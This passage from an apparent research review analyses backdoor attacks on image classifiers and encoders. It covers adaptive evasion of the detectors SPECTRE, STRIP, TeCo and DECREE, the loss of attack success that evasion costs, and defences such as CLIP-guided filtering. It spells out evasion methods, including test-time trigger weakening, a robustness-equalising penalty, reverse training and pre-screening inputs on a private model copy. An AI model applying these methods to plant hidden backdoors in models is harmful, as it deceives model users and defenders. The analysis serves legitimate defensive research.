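| Dataset and trigger | ASR, ordinary | ASR, adaptive | Removed by SPECTRE, ordinary | Removed by SPECTRE, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, blended | 89.0% | 76.5% | 96.4% | 6.9% |
| CIFAR-10, patches | 100.0% | 98.8% | 94.7% | 0.0% |
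| GTSRB, blended | 86.4% | 82.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GTSRB, patches | 99.5% | 63.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNette, blended | 93.1% | 60.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNette, patches | 98.3% | 85.7% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Evasion barely lowers attack success for patches on CIFAR-10. Both attacks in that row use the same four patches in training and at test time, and differ only in their regularization samples. For a blended trigger on ImageNette, evasion lowers attack success by 32 points. The patch comparisons on GTSRB and ImageNette are less exact because the ordinary and adaptive attacks use different patches.

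An attacker may also give up attack success without becoming harder to detect. SPECTRE missed even the ordinary blended trigger on GTSRB, so the four points of attack success lost there gave no extra protection against it. On CIFAR-10, SPECTRE found most of Adaptive-Blend's payload samples once the defender used a larger network.

### The entropy trace returns at test time

Adaptive-Patch evades detection with little loss of attack success because its test-time trigger is much stronger than the faint patches in the training data. SPECTRE searches only the training data, so it never examines an image with the full trigger.

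Qi and colleagues used STRIP both to clean the training set and to filter test inputs, with a false alarm rate of about 10% each time. It found only 21.3% of Adaptive-Patch's payload samples but flagged 99.9% of the test inputs carrying its trigger. Hiding the payload samples in latent space therefore does not by itself raise the entropy of the inputs that the attacker later submits. After training, the network's predictions are uncertain when an image has one faint patch but still confident when it has two opaque ones.

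STRIP flagged 0.7% of Adaptive-Blend's payload samples and 7.4% of its triggered test inputs, both lower than the rate for clean images. The adaptive design explains only part of this result, because STRIP had already missed most test inputs with the ordinary blended trigger.

The attacker can still choose a weaker test-time trigger after the victim has trained the model. Qi and colleagues tested four triggers for Adaptive-Patch, again at a false alarm rate of 10%. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures.

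| Trigger at test time | ASR | Flagged by STRIP | Undetected successes, estimate | Undetected successes, possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two opaque patches | 97.5% | 99.0% | 1% | 0–1% |
| A different pair of patches | 86.5% | 70.0% | 26% | 17–30% |
| The first pair at 50% and 70% opacity | 59.7% | 35.0% | 39% | 25–60% |
| One patch | 25.6% | 5.3% | 24% | 20–26% |

The estimate multiplies ASR by the share of triggered inputs that STRIP misses. For the third trigger, this is 59.7% × 65%, or about 39%. This assumes that STRIP is equally likely to flag an input whether or not the trigger works on it, which is probably false. When the trigger fails, the model responds to the image's ordinary content, and blending should change its predictions as it does for a clean input. These inputs are therefore more likely to pass STRIP, so the estimates are probably too high.

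The possible range does not depend on that assumption, provided both percentages describe the same inputs. In the attacker's worst case, the trigger works on every flagged input, so the share of inputs on which the attack succeeds undetected is ASR minus the flagged share. In the best case, the trigger fails on as many of the flagged inputs as possible. The third trigger's worst case, 25%, is still far better than the first trigger's best case, 1%. The trigger with the highest ASR performs worst of the four against STRIP.

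This evasion lowers ASR by 38 points, and the attacker has to know that a filter is in use. Without a filter, the opaque patches would succeed on 97.5% of inputs. Other ways of raising the entropy reduced ASR much less. The STRIP team's entropy manipulation kept it at 99.95%, soft labels kept it above 90% at a confidence of 0.4, and partial relabelling with four stacked triggers kept it above 94%. Those attacks changed what the model learned about the trigger, whereas this one only weakens the trigger at test time.

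### Penalising uneven robustness

Defenders sometimes design an attack against their own detector to see what evasion would cost. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, did this for TeCo, a detector that needs only the model's predicted label and no clean data. It relies on an uneven response to damage. Some kinds of image corruption destroy a trigger almost at once and others hardly affect it, whereas a clean image tends to withstand most kinds about equally well. The detector works as follows:

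1. Record the label that the model predicts for the incoming image.
2. Apply 15 kinds of corruption, such as Gaussian noise, at severities from 1 to 5. For each kind, record the lowest severity at which the label changes, or 6 if it never does.
3. Compute the standard deviation of the 15 numbers and flag the image if it exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a clean image's label changes at severity 2 under eight corruptions and at severity 3 under the other seven. The standard deviation of these severities is 0.5. If a triggered image's label changes at severity 1 under eight corruptions and never changes under the other seven, the standard deviation is about 2.5. Across seven attacks and several datasets and networks, TeCo had an average AUC of 0.943, where 0.5 is chance.

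The adaptive attacker controls training and penalises this difference. Let c(x) be the mean squared change in the model's output when a corruption is applied to image x, and let x' be the same image with the trigger. The penalty adds up

[c(x) − c(x')]²

over all images, corruptions and severities, so the model learns to react equally to damage with and without the trigger. Liu and colleagues added this penalty, with different weights, to three attacks on CIFAR-10. One used a patch, one a low-frequency pattern over the whole image, and one (SSBA) a nearly invisible pattern that differs from image to image.

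| Trigger | Penalty weight | AUC of TeCo | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0 | 0.911 | 95.0% | 91.5% |
| Patch | 0.00001 | 0.675 | 30.0% | 85.5% |
| Patch | 0.001 | 0.576 | 73.9% | 51.1% |
| Low-frequency | 0 | 0.939 | 98.9% | 92.9% |
| Low-frequency | 0.00001 | 0.867 | 94.8% | 89.6% |
| SSBA | 0 | 0.868 | 97.2% | 92.7% |
| SSBA | 0.00001 | 0.591 | 91.7% | 89.8% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that attackers can evade TeCo to some degree but lose performance. This is clearly true of the patch, which loses either most of its attack success or much of its clean accuracy. It is much less true of SSBA, where a loss of 5.5 points in ASR and 2.9 in clean accuracy leaves the detector not far above chance. The patch results may reflect unstable training as much as a real trade-off, since the smallest penalty reduced the ASR most.

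The SSBA result did not carry over to other datasets. With the same penalty weight, TeCo's AUC was 0.910 on GTSRB and 0.914 on CIFAR-100. Those tests used only one weight, so a stronger penalty might have worked better. On CIFAR-10, the penalty also changed the latent representations, although it applied only to the model's outputs. Triggered samples moved from the edge of the latent space towards the centre, where they were at similar distances from the different classes.

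### Spreading out the triggered representations

Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, studied a different kind of model, the image encoder. It learns from unlabelled images to turn each image into a vector, called an embedding, and other people then train classifiers on the embeddings. An attacker can backdoor the encoder so that any image containing the trigger gets nearly the same embedding as a chosen target image. A classifier that uses the encoder may inherit the backdoor.

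Such an encoder leaves a strong trace because it gives triggered images very similar embeddings. In one encoder, the average cosine similarity between embeddings was 0.990 for triggered images and 0.244 for clean ones. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The detector DECREE searches for the smallest pattern that raises the average similarity above 0.99 when added to different images. It flags the encoder if the pattern's size is less than 0.1 of the maximum possible input size. DECREE flagged 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and 2 of 111 clean ones.

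To evade detection, Feng and colleagues trained the encoder with a reward for making triggered embeddings less similar to one another. They trained ten encoders at each reward strength and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on a classifier built on top of each encoder.

| Weight of the reward | Size of the pattern found | Result | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.056 | detected | 99.7% | 76.2% |
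| 0.5 | 0.084 | detected | 93.6% | 73.0% |
| 1 | 0.140 | missed | 69.9% | 72.5% |
| 2 | 0.276 | missed | 31.0% | 72.1% |

The two aims conflict because embeddings that are all close to the target must be close to one another. If triggered embeddings of length 1 have an average cosine similarity of c with the target, their average similarity to one another is at least c². To bring that second average below 0.5, the attacker must lower c below about 0.71, and the classifier may then stop assigning the triggered images to the target class.

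Barely evading DECREE probably lowers ASR by less than the 30 points lost at a weight of 1. The pattern's size passes the threshold of 0.1 between weights of 0.5 and 1. If size and ASR both change linearly in that interval, an encoder at the threshold would have an ASR of about 87%. The defender could raise the threshold, but two of the 30 clean encoders with the same architecture and training data were already below it.

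Evasion may not require the reward. DECREE missed CTRL, an attack whose trigger covers the whole image instead of a patch. However, when Feng and colleagues tried two other whole-image triggers on encoders, the ASR was only about 10%, which is chance for ten classes. DECREE also missed SSLBackdoor. Feng and colleagues attribute this miss to the attack's ASR, which was below 10% and outside the range they designed the detector for.

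### Backdoors that evade detection but not removal

An attacker can sacrifice attack success to evade detectors and still lose the backdoor to a defence that doesn't use one, such as Neural Attention Distillation. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on clean data, then trains the original model to imitate the copy. In the tests of Qi and colleagues, this reduced Adaptive-Blend's ASR from 76.5% to 9.5% and Adaptive-Patch's from 97.5% to 19.5%, but clean accuracy also fell sharply, from over 91% to about 81%.

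Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, use a clue that regularization samples cannot hide, the wrong labels of the payload samples. They take CLIP, a public model that matches images with text descriptions, and compute for each training image x with label y

s = −log p(y | x)

where p is the probability that CLIP gives to the label. They call this an entropy score, but it measures how badly one label fits the image, not how spread out the predictions are. If CLIP gives "bird" a probability of 0.001 for a triggered truck, the score is 6.9. A correct label with a probability of 0.9 scores 0.1.

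A second score is meant to catch triggered images with correct labels. It is the same quantity as the first, but computed with the suspect model after five epochs of training, when triggered images of the target class already have an unusually low loss. The defence treats samples with a high first score or a low second score as triggered. It then trains the model to stop predicting their given labels and to match CLIP's predictions, while continuing ordinary training on the samples that look clean.

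On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training data poisoned, the defence cut the average attack success rate (ASR) of eleven attacks from 97.2% to 0.2%, and clean accuracy rose slightly. The clearest contrast with another defence was on FLIP, an attack that changes only labels and never puts a trigger on a training image. FLIP's ASR fell from 99.2% to 0.5%, but it was still 99.6% under Anti-Backdoor Learning, which looks for samples whose loss falls quickly.

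These eleven attacks do not include Adaptive-Blend or Adaptive-Patch, but partial relabelling should do little to protect those two, because it adds correctly labelled images and leaves the payload samples as mislabelled as before. To lower the first score, an attacker would have to choose payload images that CLIP already partly confuses with the target class, such as aeroplanes that resemble birds. The network would then rely less on the trigger to fit these labels, so it would probably learn a weaker backdoor.

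Even that might not be enough. Xu and colleagues report an attack success rate of only 0.7% after a defence that used a CLIP model with 7.5% accuracy. Such a model can hardly tell right labels from wrong ones, so much of the effect must come from the second score or from the retraining.

### Partly unlearning the backdoor

Riaz and Yu, in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, turn the cost into a method. They assume a training-controlled attack by a supplier who deliberately lowers the ASR of a finished backdoor before handing over the model. The supplier keeps a private copy and uses it to find inputs that still work. The procedure, called reverse training, has three stages:

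1. Train a clean model.
2. Plant an ordinary backdoor with a high ASR.
3. Put the trigger on training images, keep their true labels, and train on them for one epoch at a time. After each epoch, measure the ASR on held-out images, and stop once it falls below a chosen limit but remains above zero.

In the third stage, every sample is a regularization sample. A defender who had recovered the trigger could remove the backdoor in the same way, as Neural Cleanse does with its reconstructed trigger, but the attacker uses the exact trigger and stops early. Riaz and Yu plot the falling ASR but do not state the limit or the final value in the text, so it is hard to compare the success and stealth of their models with those of the other attacks.

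The experiments tested patch and blended triggers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB against four detectors. All four detected the ordinary backdoors but missed the weakened ones. Neural Cleanse no longer found an unusually small trigger for the target class. Under STRIP, the entropies of triggered and clean inputs overlapped because the weakened trigger quickly lost its effect as STRIP's blending became stronger.

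FreeEagle examines a finished model without any inputs. It optimises an internal representation for each class, as BARBIE does, and measures how strongly each representation also activates the other classes. In a backdoored model, representations of other classes activate the target class unusually strongly. On CIFAR-10, the anomaly score fell from 2.511 to 0.219 after reverse training, well below the threshold of 1.

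DeBackdoor searches for the most effective trigger on the suspect model. It scores each candidate with a continuous version of attack success rate (ASR), which gives the search a smooth objective.

| Dataset | Clean model | Ordinary backdoor | Weakened backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| GTSRB | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.15 |

The weakened models still score slightly above the clean ones on all three datasets. Whether a defender could use this difference depends on how much clean models' scores vary. Riaz and Yu report a verdict for each setting instead of a detection rate over many models.

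Scores for individual classes did not consistently identify the target class. With a blended trigger on GTSRB, the target class still had the highest score of all 43 classes, at 0.50, so a defender who investigated the top class would have chosen correctly, although another class reached 0.43. With a white patch on CIFAR-10, the target class had the lowest score of the ten, at 0.15, while an unrelated class reached 0.40. Training on correctly labelled triggered images may have pushed the model away from the target class, much as Adaptive-Patch left its target class too easy to override under BARBIE.

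The STRIP result is less surprising if the trigger fails on most inputs, because those inputs are then practically clean and their entropies should overlap with those of clean inputs. The attacker cares about the few inputs on which the trigger works. These may well have lower entropy than the rest, for the same reason that the estimates of undetected successes for Adaptive-Patch are probably too high. However, the attacker can run STRIP on the private copy and submit only inputs on which the trigger works and that pass the test.

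### Compared with an ordinary adversarial example

An attacker who can search for inputs on a private copy of the model may not need a backdoor. They could instead use adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes, computed from the model's gradients, that cause a wrong prediction. These work on clean models too, so there is no tampering to discover. Gao, Kim and colleagues raised a similar objection to weak backdoors in 2019.

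Riaz and Yu counted the optimisation steps needed to move an image into the target class. They needed about 30 steps on average for clean images on a clean model, but about two on a weakened model for triggered images on which the trigger alone had failed. They conclude that the weakened model keeps a bias towards the target class.

The comparison changes both the model and the starting image. The trigger might move an image towards the target class even on a clean model. Testing triggered images on the clean model and clean images on the weakened one would separate the two effects.

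The number of steps is also a poor measure of what the attacker gains. Thirty steps take little computing time, and the attacker can run them in private. Smaller changes to the image would help the attacker, but the number of steps does not show how large the changes were, and the trigger adds another change.

The backdoor's resistance to filtering is a better argument for it. Riaz and Yu reduced the number of colour levels in each image and then blurred it, which removed the effect of 80% of the ordinary adversarial examples but only 0.05% of the backdoor inputs. The test seems to cover only backdoor inputs on which the trigger works by itself. If so, inputs that needed two extra optimisation steps might not survive the filtering, because those steps add the same kind of fragile change as an adversarial example.

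An attacker who can choose the image may need only the inputs on which the trigger works by itself. If the attacker tries 50 unrelated images, the chance of finding at least one that works is 92% with an ASR of 5%, and 39% with an ASR of 1%. Such a backdoor is much less useful to an attacker who needs one particular photograph to be misclassified, or who wants other people to use the trigger on whatever images they have.

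A clean model sometimes outputs the target class by mistake. A CIFAR-10 model with 92% clean accuracy misclassifies 8% of images. If the errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it assigns about 0.9% of images from other classes to any given target. A backdoor with an ASR of 1% would therefore give the attacker little more than they could get by searching for images that a clean model already misclassifies as the target. A useful backdoor needs an ASR higher than the same trigger achieves on a clean model, not just above zero.
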